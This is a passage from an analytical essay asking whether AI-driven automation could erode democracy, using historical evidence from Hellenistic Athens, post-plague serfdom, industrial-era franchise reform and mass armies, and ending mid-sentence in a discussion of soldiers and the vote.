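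These explanations are compatible, and historians have too few well-documented cities to separate their effects. The military explanation has the best contemporary source, and it is the only one in which ordinary people could force political change.

### Coups, conquest and restoration

In 411 BC, after a major defeat in a long war with Sparta, a powerful clique persuaded the Athenian assembly to vote democracy away in the hope that a narrower government would do better. The new government did worse, and democracy returned within a year. Sparta won the war in 404 BC and imposed a small ruling group, which led to civil war. The Athenians restored democracy in 403 BC and kept it for eighty years.

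Macedon, a kingdom to the north, then became the strongest power in Greece. Its king, Philip, defeated Athens and its allies at Chaeronea in 338 BC. *The Death of Athenian Democracy* (Lane, 2026) describes how the Athenians responded by passing a law against any attempt to overthrow the democracy, and how their council put up a bronze statue of Democracy a few years later. Philip's son, Alexander the Great, died in 323 BC, and Athens joined a revolt that Macedon crushed the following year. The Macedonian ruler Antipater installed a garrison and took the vote from well over half of the citizens.

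Lane distinguishes two things people mean when they ask whether Athens was still a democracy: whether it was independent of foreign rule, and how many Athenians could take part. In the century after Chaeronea, one often changed without the other.

| Year (BC) | Event | Who took part | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 338 | Philip wins at Chaeronea | All male citizens | Much reduced |
| 322 | Antipater installs a garrison | Fewer than half of the former voters | Lost |
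| 317 | Demetrius of Phalerum rules as "caretaker" for Macedon | Citizens with enough property | Lost |
| 307 | Another Demetrius, "the Besieger", drives him out | All male citizens | Restored in name only |
| 287 | Athens revolts against the Besieger | All male citizens | Partial, with Macedonian troops still at the port |
| 262 | Macedon defeats Athens again | The assembly meets but decides little | Lost |
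| 229 | Athens frees itself from Macedon | Democratic institutions recover | Regained |

No single date adequately marks the end of Athenian democracy. The poorest Athenians regained the vote in 307 BC because a foreign warlord wanted the city's support against a rival. Fifty years later, the assembly still met as regularly as ever, but the Macedonian king decided Athens' foreign policy.

### Did Greek democracy die in 322 BC?

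In *Hellenistische Demokratie*, Grieb (2008) studies Athens, Miletus and the islands of Cos and Rhodes in the Hellenistic period, the three centuries after Alexander. He finds that all four remained democracies, with some interruptions at Athens, until Rome came to dominate them. He argues against the long-held view among historians that the period was an afterword to Greek democracy.

*The Allure of Consensus and the Perseverance of Minority* (Buraselis, 2026) examines some of the best evidence, the vote counts that cities carved in stone. Late in the second century BC, the citizens of Colophon in Asia Minor voted 1,326 to 16 to honour a man who had negotiated for them with Rome. An Athenian decree from around 100 BC passed by 3,461 votes to 155. In Beroia, in Macedonia itself, officials recorded that a law on running the gymnasium passed with one vote against.

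These numbers show that thousands of people still voted and that officials counted dissent honestly. They are weaker evidence that the assemblies decided anything important. Many surviving decrees honour benefactors, and a majority of more than 95% suggests that little was at stake or that the real argument had taken place elsewhere.

Many other decrees were unanimous. The historian Luigi Moretti saw this as a sign of disillusionment, arguing that cities united when they had little freedom left. Philippe Gauthier disagreed, pointing out that some cities published only the votes in favour, to show that enough people had approved, so others may still have objected. Buraselis adds that explicit declarations of unanimity became the rule only under the emperor Augustus, at the end of the first century BC. If unanimity is a symptom of decline, this timing suggests that Rome was more responsible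 than Macedon.

A reviewer of Grieb's *Hellenistische Demokratie* for the *Bryn Mawr Classical Review* accepts that democracies existed in this period but thinks Grieb trusts official documents too much. A decree could use the standard phrase about what the people had resolved whether or not they had a real choice. In *Hellenistic Cities and Democracies*, Mari also questions the popular idea that Greek cities converged on a single democratic model derived from Athens. Renewed study of these cities has made it hard to maintain that democracy vanished in 322 BC, but it has not shown that a typical citizen in 200 BC had as much power as one in 400 BC.

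Historians disagree less about what happened under Rome. Augustus took over defence and much of the administration of justice, which cities had handled for centuries. According to Brélaz (2025), the word *dēmokratia* gave way to neutral terms such as *politeia* ("constitution"). He takes this as a sign that conservative aristocrats now dominated city government, though not as proof that all democratic practice had ended. At Athens, the council of the Areopagus was back in charge. The Roman politician Cicero remarked that when people said a council ruled Athens, they were understood to mean the Areopagus.

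The lesson of the Greek case depends on which side of this dispute is right. If democracy died in 322 BC, it lasted less than two centuries and an army ended it in a single year, which is nothing like voters gradually handing decisions to machines. If it survived until Rome, it lasted about four centuries at Athens, with interruptions, and faded slowly. Kings took control of foreign policy and Rome later took defence and justice, while the assemblies went on meeting. This looks much more like the way people might lose control to AI, with familiar institutions still in place and less and less for them to decide. But outside powers took those decisions from the Greeks, whereas voters might hand decisions to AI because it is better at making them.

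### Superior knowledge or conquest?

The 2015 Stratfor essay nevertheless treats Greece as the one useful precedent for a move from voters to algorithms. Its argument has four steps.

1. Democracy is the most efficient and the fairest way to decide when nobody has privileged access to the right answer.
2. Alexander and his successors achieved so much that many Greeks came to think some people did have such access, and democracy lost both of its justifications.
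3. Computers will learn what voters want better than voters know it themselves. People will then assume that computers also know better than politicians what needs to be done.
4. Elections and politicians will therefore come to seem dispensable, as democracy did in Greece around 300 BC.

The author predicts that we will be "salami-sliced into a post-democratic order" as machines prove more competent in one area after another, rather than face one great choice between people and machines. He observes that people once worried about computers controlling traffic lights and stopped worrying when the lights worked.

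His evidence for the third step was modest even in 2015. When researchers tested a computer model on the justices' votes since 1953, it correctly predicted 71% of Supreme Court cases, but an amateur from Queens managed 80%. An algorithm that read political tweets got many details of that year's British election right but the relative totals of the two main parties badly wrong. AI has improved greatly since then, so these examples are little evidence of whether the step will eventually hold. The step also has a gap, because predicting what voters want does not show which policies would work.

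The essay is weakest on Greece itself. When Alexander demanded worship as a god in 324 BC, the Athenian politician Demosthenes replied sarcastically that Alexander could be the son of Zeus, and of Poseidon too if he liked. Athens revolted as soon as Alexander died. The essay's other main example is Demetrius the Besieger, to whom the Athenians offered divine honours when he arrived in 307 BC. But they were thanking him for restoring their democracy and giving the poorest citizens their votes back, and he had a fleet in their harbour. Twenty years later they rebelled against him. After regaining their independence in 229 BC, the Athenians removed the Macedonian royal family from their public prayers.

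Athens even had a ruler with a serious claim to superior knowledge. Demetrius of Phalerum, who governed for Macedon from 317 to 307 BC, had studied philosophy under Aristotle's successor and wrote books on law, constitutions and political leadership. A Macedonian garrison kept him in power, but Lane describes a fairly mild regime, in which he led by public speeches and kept many of the old institutions. If Athenians had been ready to give up the vote for rule by an expert, he should have been popular. When he fell, they tore down his statues and, according to a later writer, turned some of them into chamber pots.

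The kings relied more on winning wars than on being wise. *A Survey on Political Rights of Individuals*, from the European Center for Populism Studies, cites the historian Arthur Eckstein, who emphasises how heavily their legitimacy depended on conquest. The Athenians lost their votes in 322 BC after losing a war, so a belief that the kings were superhuman did not create the new order. A defender of the essay could reply that conquest persuaded the Greeks that the kings were superhuman, and some worshippers may well have believed it, but any such belief only helped the new order to last.

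Morris seems to have come round to this view. In a 2016 Stratfor column, which refers back to an earlier one on supercomputers and algorithms, he writes that the Greeks finally abandoned democracy because larger empires absorbed their cities, not because they had found something better. He also discusses Germany in 1933 and several other countries that turned to authoritarian rule, so Greece was never quite his only comparison. In his first column for Stratfor, Morris (2015) had warned that analogies with a single past case often reveal more about the analyst's assumptions than about the world. The 2015 essay repeats that warning and then relies on a single case because he could find no other.

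The first step of his argument could be right whatever happened in Greece, because one justification for democracy would be weaker if a machine made better decisions than voters. But Athens is a poor guide to how voters would react. When Athenians needed expertise, they elected generals whom they could replace the following year. They did sometimes delegate more permanently. In the 340s BC, Demosthenes, the great defender of the democracy, persuaded them to let the Areopagus act against suspected wrongdoers without consulting the assembly. That council was running the city by Cicero's time, but this is weak evidence that a small delegation can grow. The Roman general Sulla, who had sacked Athens in 86 BC, probably restored the council's authority over the city's officials.

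Macedon and Rome had military force that the Greek cities could not match. The closest parallel with AI would be a state or faction that used it to gain a similar advantage, which would not depend on anyone believing that its machines governed well.

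## Scarce workers, industry and the vote

If rowers gained a say in Athens because the city could not fight without them, other workers might gain one when they are scarce. The Black Death is the closest history comes to an experiment on this. Between 1347 and 1351 the plague killed between 30% and 60% of Europe's people but left the land, tools and buildings intact, so the survivors' labour became far more valuable. Full automation would instead leave people alive but make their labour almost worthless. If scarcity gave medieval workers political power, there is some reason to fear that automation could reduce the power workers have now.

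### Plague and politics in Germany

Gingerich and Vogler (2021), in *Pandemics and Political Development*, tested the idea on German-speaking central Europe. Death rates there varied enormously, with Bremen losing between half and two-thirds of its people and Nuremberg only a tenth. The region also had no central ruler who could impose the same institutions everywhere, so local habits could last.

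Gingerich and Vogler's argument starts with serfs, peasants who owed a lord work and could not freely leave his land. Where the plague killed many people, neighbouring lords had crops rotting in the fields and were eager to hire, so a serf could earn much more elsewhere and was readier to risk running away. Lords could keep wages down only if they all agreed not to poach each other's workers, and the scarcer workers became, the more each lord gained by breaking the agreement. Where few people died, lords could still police their serfs and keep to the agreement. Serfdom therefore faded first where the plague was worst. There, land ownership spread, towns grew, and townspeople began to elect mayors and councils. Gingerich and Vogler argue that centuries later, voters in these places were less inclined to take instructions from the local landowner.

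To measure exposure, they gave each place a score equal to the sum, over all recorded outbreaks, of

mortality × (1 − distance)^*k*

with distance rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They tried five values of *k* from 3 to 15, and a higher value gives distant outbreaks less weight. For example, an outbreak that killed half of a town at a distance of 0.1 adds 0.36 to the score if *k* is 3, but only 0.10 if *k* is 15. They counted the surrounding outbreaks because workers move. A single stricken town could soon refill from healthy countryside, but a stricken region could not.

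The table gives the change that went with one standard deviation more exposure.

| Outcome | Places compared | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Town introduced elections for local office, 1300–1500 | 325 towns | Chance up from about 14% to 22% |
| Inequality of landholding, late nineteenth century (0 is equal, 1 is one owner) | 397 districts | Down 0.04 to 0.06 |
| Conservative Party vote, 1871 | 382 districts | Down 11 to 14 percentage points |
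| Nazi vote, 1930 | 3,347 towns | Down 2 to 3 points |
| Nazi vote, July 1932 | 1,037 counties | Down 3 to 9 points |

The effect on the Conservative vote is large, since the party's predicted share in a district with average exposure was only about 15%. The party defended the privileges of the landed aristocracy and opposed popular democracy, so a low vote for it is a fair sign of independence from landowners. The evidence on town elections matters more for the theory, because it comes from the period when the scarcity of workers should have had its effect, but it is less robust. Usually only men with property could vote in these elections. When Gingerich and Vogler accounted for other features of the towns, they had data for just 86 of them, and the effect lost statistical significance in one of the five versions.

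The biggest difficulty is that the plague was mildest in the north-east, which differed from the rest of Germany in many other ways, including its history of conquest by crusading knights. Gingerich and Vogler's main results held through a long series of checks, such as accounting for Prussian rule and the share of Catholics. Still, neighbouring districts resemble each other for many reasons, so the 397 districts provide far fewer than 397 independent cases, and something else could have produced the pattern over the five centuries.

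### Serfdom in the east

In much of eastern Europe, peasants became less free after the plague. They had been relatively free in 1300 because lords had needed to attract settlers from the west, but by the seventeenth century many could not leave their lord's land without his permission. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that a scarcity of workers should lead to serfdom, since it gives lords who would otherwise have to pay high wages a strong reason to use force. But western Europe had also lost workers, and serfdom declined there. As VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts, the historian Robert Brenner concluded from this contrast that the ratio of land to workers could not explain serfdom at all.

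Gingerich and Vogler answer that the east never suffered the same shock, because the plague arrived there late and killed fewer people. Peters (2023) gives a different explanation in *Government finance and imposition of serfdom after the Black Death*. In an earlier version of the article, she wrote that death rates were quite consistent across Europe, but nearly all the figures she listed came from the west and Scandinavia. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the plague killed fewer people in the east, and her figures include too little data from there to settle it.

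Her own explanation is that the outcome depended on who paid for wars. The plague hurt nobles everywhere, because wages rose while grain became cheaper. The price of English wheat fell by about half over the following century. Nobles all over Europe asked their rulers for help. In 1444 an official in Prussia passed on complaints from knights whose servants were demanding too much money. The knights wanted a law to stop any peasant from leaving without a letter from his lord. Kings who could tax or borrow from rich towns had little reason to agree to such requests, while rulers who depended on nobles to finance their armies gave them what they wanted. However, rulers issued 84 of the 92 serfdom laws in her data between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, well over a hundred years after the Black Death. Later plagues kept labour scarce, but the first one can hardly have been the immediate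 cause.

In *Pandemic Shock and Economic Divergence*, Dittmar and Bosshart also trace the difference to politics. Eastern and western German cities had developed similarly before the plague, although power was more fragmented in the west. Afterwards, construction and manufacturing fell by a third in the east relative to the west, and local self-government advanced only in the west.

Estonia is the hardest test of the view that losing enough workers frees the rest. Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, collected thousands of records of the work that Estonian serfs owed their lords, and compared manors before and after three later plagues. The last, in 1710–12, killed an estimated 57% of the population, towards the top of the range for the Black Death. Manors that lost more people later demanded more work. In 1732 the average was about 27 days of labour a week for every six hectares or so,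 an area that two to four families might share. A manor whose population had halved demanded roughly four days more than one that had lost nobody. The two earlier plagues had much smaller effects in the same direction. Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) found that lords in Bohemia in 1757 also extracted more forced labour in villages where workers were scarcer.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky have a theory that fits what happened in both western and eastern Europe. Scarcity makes a worker more valuable, which gives the lord a stronger motive to hold on to him, but it also gives the worker better alternatives if he can reach them. In western Europe he could often reach a free town. In Estonia, German-speaking landowners controlled access to the towns and sent back each other's runaways.

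People therefore had leverage only if their work was valuable and they could withhold it. AI could weaken their ability to withhold work well before full automation, for instance by helping employers track people or share information about troublemakers. One mildly comforting difference is that lords enserfed peasants because they needed them, whereas someone whose machines do all the work would have no use for serfs.

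### The kind of worker that factories needed

Industry created a huge demand for labour, but at first workers gained little from it. *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023) explains this by the type of worker each generation of machines needed. Early factories broke skilled crafts down into simple tasks that almost anyone could do, so they needed many workers but could easily replace any one of them. Labour's share of British national income fell from around 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Because inequality was so high, property owners thought universal suffrage would ruin them, and they were willing to share the vote only with well-off townspeople.

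The next generation of machines ran on electricity and were later used on assembly lines. They required workers who could read instructions and make repairs. These workers were harder to replace, and their pay rose. The average annual wage in the American car industry went from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. Boix argues that this large and fairly prosperous working class seemed less of a threat to property, so elites could accept giving it the vote.

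The timing fits only loosely. France and Switzerland gave all men the vote in 1848, long before the assembly line. The share of independent states with competitive elections and votes for all men doubled from about a fifth in 1914 to 42% soon after the First World War. That is rather sudden for a change in factory methods, and suggests that the war itself was responsible. By 1940 only 13 such countries remained. But Boix's distinction is useful for thinking about AI. He argues that computers have already strained democratic politics by shifting rewards towards the highly skilled. Highly general AI could do the work of the highly skilled as well, and then no kind of worker would be hard to replace.

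### Why elites might give power away

Boix explains why elites came to fear the vote less, but they still needed a reason to grant it. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) gave the best-known account of that reason in *A Theory of Political Transitions*. In their model, a rich elite controls the government, and the poor have no vote but can threaten a revolution. The threat is only occasionally serious, typically in a recession, when people have less to lose from turmoil. An elite facing a serious threat has three main options.

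1. They can use force, which is expensive and may fail.
2. They can promise to share more of their wealth. But everyone knows that the danger will pass, and that the elites will then have no reason to keep their word.
3. They can extend the vote. This gives the poor a say in later years too, when they could no longer mount a revolution, so it makes the promise believable.

Elites choose the vote when the threat is real, nobody trusts their promises, and democracy would cost them less than repression.

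To illustrate the comparison with invented numbers, suppose the elites have an income of 100 a year and the poor could carry out a successful revolution in one year out of five. A revolution would take everything from the elites and, after the destruction, leave the poor better off by 20 a year.

The elites could hand over at most 60 in a dangerous year and would pay nothing in the other four. Their promise is therefore worth 60 ÷ 5 = 12 a year to the poor, less than the 20 a revolution is worth, so the poor would revolt. Repression would cost the elites an average of 40 a year in soldiers, prisons and lost production. If the poor had the vote, they would tax the elites 25 every year, safe or dangerous. The poor prefer this to a revolution, and the elites prefer it to repression.

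Now suppose full automation arrives. Machines watch the streets, and jailing protesters no longer reduces production, so repression costs 5. Most voters have no wages and live on public money, so they would tax the elites 60.

| What the elites keep each year | Before automation | After full automation |
|---|---|---|
| If they repress | 60 | 95 |
| If they grant the vote | 75 | 40 |

This result depends on the invented costs. If automation also raised the elites' income to 1,000 and voters still asked for only 60, the elites would keep 940 under democracy and 995 under repression. Elites with even a mild dislike of violence might then accept democracy. But a majority can always raise the tax next year, so the elites' choice would depend on what they expected voters to demand.

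More surprisingly, a permanent threat of revolt can help elites keep power, because it makes their promises to the poor believable. If the poor could revolt in one year out of two, a promise would be worth up to 30 a year, and the elites could buy peace without sharing power. Germany in the 1880s may be an example, since its rulers faced a growing socialist movement and introduced social insurance while keeping real power away from parliament.

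The table describes a country that is not yet a democracy. In an established democracy, elites would have to take the vote away. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy redistributes income, so elites may support a coup if they would lose more to taxes than to the coup. Very unequal countries may therefore swing back and forth between regimes. After full automation, how much elites would lose in a coup would depend heavily on who commanded the machines that replaced police and soldiers. If an elected government commanded those machines, the elites in the example could not simply choose repression.

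### Riots, machines and the Reform Act of 1832

Several reforms have closely followed revolutions. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* gives the example of 1848, when uprisings in France and parts of Germany came before democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. But the same ideas were spreading through all these countries, so the sequence alone does not show that fear of revolution caused the reforms.

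Before Britain's Reform Act of 1832, Manchester had no member of Parliament of its own, while some nearly deserted boroughs had two. The Act moved seats to the growing towns and gave the vote to more middle-class men, though roughly four men in five still could not vote. In the two years before it passed, farm labourers across southern and eastern England burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines, often in the name of an imaginary leader called Captain Swing.

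In *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, published in 2015, the economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the Swing riots within ten kilometres of each English constituency. Most of the riots took place between the elections of 1830 and 1831, so they could see whether the small, privileged electorate changed its mind after violence nearby. Constituencies close to more riots elected more politicians who favoured reform, which is good evidence that fear moved some voters. In a later study of the House of Commons vote of March 1831, which reformers won by a single vote, they found that peaceful campaigning, political self-interest and, to some extent, violence in towns influenced members of Parliament, but violence in the countryside did not.

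The rioters gained nothing from the Act. The government hanged 19 of them and shipped hundreds more to Australia, and most farm labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote. Britain's elites repressed the labourers and gave the middle class the vote. A model with only one group of poor people cannot produce that combination.

The machines were an important cause of the riots. Threshing grain by hand had kept labourers employed through the winter, and the new machines did it with far fewer people. In their 2020 article *Rage against the Machines*, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth used newspaper advertisements to locate threshing machines, and found more riots where farmers had them. Farmers might have avoided buying machines where labourers were already restless, so the economists also used soil type, which helps to predict where the machines spread, and still found the link. There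 was less rioting where labourers could find other work nearby, and more where the enclosure of common land had already made them poorer.

These studies suggest that machines put people out of work, the unemployed rioted, and the riots helped to widen the franchise. That looks like the opposite of what the example above predicts for automation. The labourers had lost much of the power that came from being needed, but they could still set fire to haystacks, and rural England had hardly any police to stop them. Job losses alone may therefore make elites more willing to share power. The example's gloomy prediction depends on automation also making unrest easy to suppress.

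### Did industry work through wealth, and did elites need a threat?

Richer countries are much more likely to be democracies. If growth causes democracy, AI might strengthen democracy by making countries richer. But *Income and Democracy*, a 2008 paper by Acemoglu, Robinson and two other economists, compared each country with itself over time and found that faster income growth in the later twentieth century did not make countries more democratic. The economists think events centuries ago set some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

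In a 2011 article, Boix replied that these decades were the wrong ones to examine, because many rich countries were already democracies by then, so further growth could not make them democratic. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, he found that growth did promote democracy, although less so in countries that were already rich and in periods when the great powers supported dictatorships. His longer period is better suited to the question, but his finding offers rich democracies little reassurance about AI, because they have already had most of the benefit. It is also hard to know whether income would have had the same effect if most people had not earned it by working.

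Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico doubt that elites needed a threat. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), they argue that many members of the elite stood to gain from a wider franchise. When few people can vote, politicians can win by doing favours for a small group whose votes could go either way, and the rest of the elite pays. As the electorate grows, these favours become too expensive, and politicians have to compete by offering things that benefit everybody, like clean water. Nineteenth-century British cities badly needed sewers, and rich people caught cholera too. The account fits less well with the House of Lords, which gave way in 1832 only after months of unrest and a threat to create enough new peers to outvote it.

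In their 2014 book *Inequality and Democratization*, Ben Ansell and David Samuels emphasize a different group, people who had recently grown rich from industry and trade but had no political power. They feared that the government would take their money, so they demanded representation to protect it. On this view, democracy is more likely when new fortunes are growing, even though this raises income inequality, and less likely when a few families own the land. The account explains fairly well why the Reform Act rewarded factory owners and shopkeepers.

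If Lizzeri and Persico are right, a broad franchise could still appeal to elites who want good public services under full automation, though they would no longer need schools to train a workforce. If Ansell and Samuels are right, much depends on whether AI wealth is spread among many owners who fear the government. Such owners would want courts and a parliament, but could protect themselves without giving the vote to people who own nothing.

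### Garfinkel's valley

In the second half of his essay on whether democracy is a fad, Garfinkel makes an argument about automation that builds mostly on Acemoglu and Robinson. He first explains why industry made elites less afraid of voters. Aristocrats owned land, which a hostile majority could easily divide up. A car factory is much harder to divide without ruining it, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefited from some things voters wanted, such as public schools, because they needed educated workers.

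At the same time, refusing reform became more dangerous. People in cities could gather quickly, mass armies armed ordinary men, and a strike at one point in a long supply chain could stop production everywhere else.

Full automation would undo most of this. Striking or refusing conscription would achieve nothing if machines did the work and the fighting, and automated systems might put down protests better than people can. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Much of the population might live on welfare, nobody could claim that the rich had earned their wealth by working harder, and taxing the owners of machines would disrupt the economy less than taxing people who might stop working. Spending on ordinary people would no longer make the economy grow. Garfinkel concludes that we may be living in a brief period between industrialisation and widespread automation when conditions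 happen to suit democracy.

He thinks such theories are very hard to confirm and that this one leaves out culture, but that it captures "some respectable portion of the truth". The tests above support about that much confidence. Fear of unrest influenced some British voters in 1831, but the gains went to people who had not rioted, and rival theories explain part of the same history.

The argument is also stronger for dictatorships than for democracies. A dictator who no longer needs workers has less reason to hold an election. Voters in a democracy can already tax the machines and decide who controls them, and Garfinkel's reasoning implies that they should not wait until their labour has lost its value to do so. Even if they act in time, a government that depended on a few AI companies for its revenue would face some of the same temptations as one that depends on oil.

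His point about factories might also apply less well to AI than it seems, because data centres are much harder to move abroad than software. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint, argues that the current need for computing power has concentrated capital and increased investment in fixed assets, which gives technology companies a stronger interest in controlling their regulators. Like a landowner, the owner of a data centre cannot easily move it out of reach of hostile voters, and so has more reason to stop them from winning.

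### Inequality before full automation

Democracy could suffer long before labour loses all its value. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a feedback loop. If AI makes incomes much more unequal, the rich gain more influence over politics, corruption spreads, and discontented voters turn to populists. A weakened democracy is then less able to tax and redistribute, so inequality rises further. A sudden wave of job losses could speed this up.

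This seems to conflict with Ansell and Samuels, who link rising income inequality to more democracy, but the two pairs mostly discuss different situations. People with new fortunes may help bring down an aristocracy that excludes them, whereas in an existing democracy they already have a vote and can buy much more influence. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise expect inequality to make democracy harder to keep.

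Bell and Korinek recommend steering AI towards helping workers instead of replacing them, ending tax rules that favour machines over employees, enforcing competition law, and limiting the role of money in politics. They also want stronger unions, particularly in office jobs. Stronger unions make sense for the next few years, but they rely on workers' leverage, which full automation would remove. If that happens, Bell and Korinek say only that countries may need another way to distribute income, and that governments should not make people work to receive it.

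### Who gets to write the bargain?

AI companies have started to propose such arrangements themselves. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week without loss of pay, a public wealth fund and a tax on robots, and Anthropic has floated taxes on computing power and help for workers displaced by automation. In *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall argues that this will not work, because the people affected by a change have usually had to force the powerful to agree to social contracts. Franklin Roosevelt's advisers designed the New Deal while workers were occupying factories and the populist senator Huey Long was demanding something more radical. Britain's post-war welfare state followed wartime mobilisation and decades of union organising.

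Hall also doubts that the public would regard a deal as legitimate if the companies had written it to protect their own position. He thinks such a deal would be too modest, since some American politicians already demand rent control and state-run grocery stores even though the job losses the companies predict have not happened. If they did, he would expect calls to ban AI from whole sectors or to require workers' consent before a firm automates their jobs. He would like the companies to focus on publishing data about how people use AI and whom it displaces, so that everyone can bargain from the same facts.

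Hall's historical claim is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's, and two famous cases don't prove it. Bismarck's social insurance came from above, although the socialists had frightened him. But if Hall is right, his argument is rather worrying alongside Garfinkel's. Workers can win a bargain only while they have leverage, and they may not organise until many of them have lost their jobs. The vote gives them some protection, because unemployed people can still vote.

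Hall guesses that Americans would begin to organise a real backlash if unemployment rose by two percentage points and people blamed AI. In recent elections, each extra point of unemployment has reduced the vote share of the president's party by about one point, so a two-point rise could have lost Donald Trump the 2024 election if his party had then held the presidency. Hall admits the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates also come from ordinary recessions, and nobody knows how voters would react if unemployment rose while the economy boomed.

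It is also not clear that they would ask for money. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. One worker in five would keep their job even if offered 120% of their pay to leave it. People who valued their work for its purpose, company or status reacted more sharply than others to the prospect of AI harming jobs in their industry, and became more likely to call the political system rigged. Jacobs, who works at Oxford and Google DeepMind, adds that workers hurt by earlier automation have often moved towards right-wing populists who do not promise more welfare. Real voters may therefore be harder to satisfy than the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, who want redistribution and so would accept a large enough transfer.

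### AI and jobs in 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Hall, writing in May 2026, found hardly any sign of this in American employment figures. Recent graduates now have a slightly higher unemployment rate than workers in general, which is unusual, but the gap began in late 2018, four years before ChatGPT.

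The best evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), an update of their 2025 study of payroll records, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers. They did not find the same across the whole workforce. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing experienced staff, in which case the effect would be slow to appear in the overall unemployment rate.

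Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, reports that Acemoglu thinks anyone who dismisses current AI as a parrot has their head in the sand. But Acemoglu sees little evidence of wide adoption outside programming, and says employment in customer service has barely moved. He wants governments to redirect AI towards tools that make workers more productive, and to stop taxing wages more heavily than capital gains. If 50% to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable, he told Lichtenberg, "I don't think we can have a liberal democracy".

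His reasoning has shifted somewhat since 2001. He now describes shared prosperity as the main promise that held liberal democracy together, and he fears what happens when voters stop believing that promise. On that view, democracy could fail because citizens turn against it, even if elites never try to take the vote away.

Most economists do not expect joblessness on anything like that scale. Hall cites a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute in which they predicted American unemployment of only 6% in 2030 and in 2050, even if AI advances rapidly. However, unemployment figures leave out people who have stopped looking for work, and the economists were far less certain how many people would do so. Their forecasts for the share of adults working or looking for work in 2050 ranged from 45% to about 65%, the latter slightly higher than in recent years.

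## Mass armies, obedient soldiers and political rights

Rulers have needed people to fight for them as well as work for them. Votes for all men spread suddenly around the First World War, which suggests that soldiers may have had leverage of their own. Soldiers can fight half-heartedly against a foreign enemy or refuse to act against their own people. Machines that fight might take away both kinds of leverage, but the historical evidence for the two is very different.

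### The share who fight and the price of weapons

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski set out the classic theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). The History News Network's *Stanislav Andreski* summarises his view that economic power is derivative and the only irreducible power is the ability to compel people by violence, so those who wield it nearly always form the top layer of society. He measured how widely a society shares this power by its military participation ratio, the proportion of the population that the state uses for war. When the ratio is high, rulers depend on more people and inequality should fall. He also thought it mattered how easily an armed minority could suppress everyone else. Automated forces could both lower the participation ratio and make suppression easier.

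George Orwell emphasized the price of weapons in *You and the Atom Bomb* (October 1945). He suggested that expensive weapons tend to produce despotism, while a cheap and simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", as long as nobody can counter it. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical, and muskets, rifles and hand grenades democratic. The musket was effective and almost any country could make it, which in his view made the American and French revolutions possible. Because only three or four countries could build an atomic bomb, he feared that a few super-states would divide the world and that the people they ruled would lose all power to revolt.

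This prediction was mostly wrong. Dozens of colonies became independent in the following decades, and the number of democracies rose for most of the nuclear age. The Vietnamese communists outlasted the United States and Afghan rebels outlasted the Soviet Union, although both invaders had nuclear weapons. A government can hardly use a nuclear weapon on a city it wants to keep ruling, so the most powerful weapon may matter less for politics than one that can be used in the streets. Cheap guns don't reliably make people free either. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) finds little correlation between democracy and a heavily armed citizenry. Libyans had 15.5 guns for every 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO air power to help them remove Muammar al-Qaddafi.

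### Railways and the mass army

In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) study why armies grew, using figures they collected for thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Soldiers can walk to a battle, but somebody has to carry their food and ammunition. Before railways, a large army lived off the land it crossed, and Napoleon's armies moved so fast partly because they would otherwise have starved. France was the first country to make serious military use of railways, in its Italian campaign of 1859.

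| Century | Average size of a great power's forces in a war year | Share of its population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Comparing each country with itself, they found that wartime forces were about two million larger after 1859 and about 1.2 million smaller from 1970, around when cruise missiles became practical. They found no significant jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with inventing the nation in arms. Governments might have built railways because they wanted big armies, but other research suggests that states expecting war mostly took over existing lines rather than laying more track.

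Much of the pattern comes from the world wars, and the railway results change considerably when both are excluded. The evidence on missiles is weaker still, because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and nuclear weapons arrived in the same period. Even so, the mass army seems to have lasted only about a century.

Several democracies have already stopped needing mass armies. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote from the men it no longer drafted. People can evidently keep the vote after the state stops needing them as soldiers, at least where they are still useful as workers and taxpayers.

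### Why soldiers might get the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers a model of why governments might share power with soldiers instead of simply paying them. It is much like Acemoglu and Robinson's model, except that elites fear a foreign enemy instead of a revolution. A conscript can shirk in battle without his officers noticing, so he needs a reason to fight hard. In both models, the vote makes it believable that elites will keep a promise of money after the danger has passed.

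To see how this works, suppose elites have an income of 100 a year and soldiers will fight hard only for a lasting 20 a year. If the elites stop paying in peacetime, they save 20 a year until the next war, which they then lose. Let *q* be the chance of war each year and *L* the income that defeat would cost them every year afterwards. If they discount future income at 5% a year, keeping the promise is worthwhile only when

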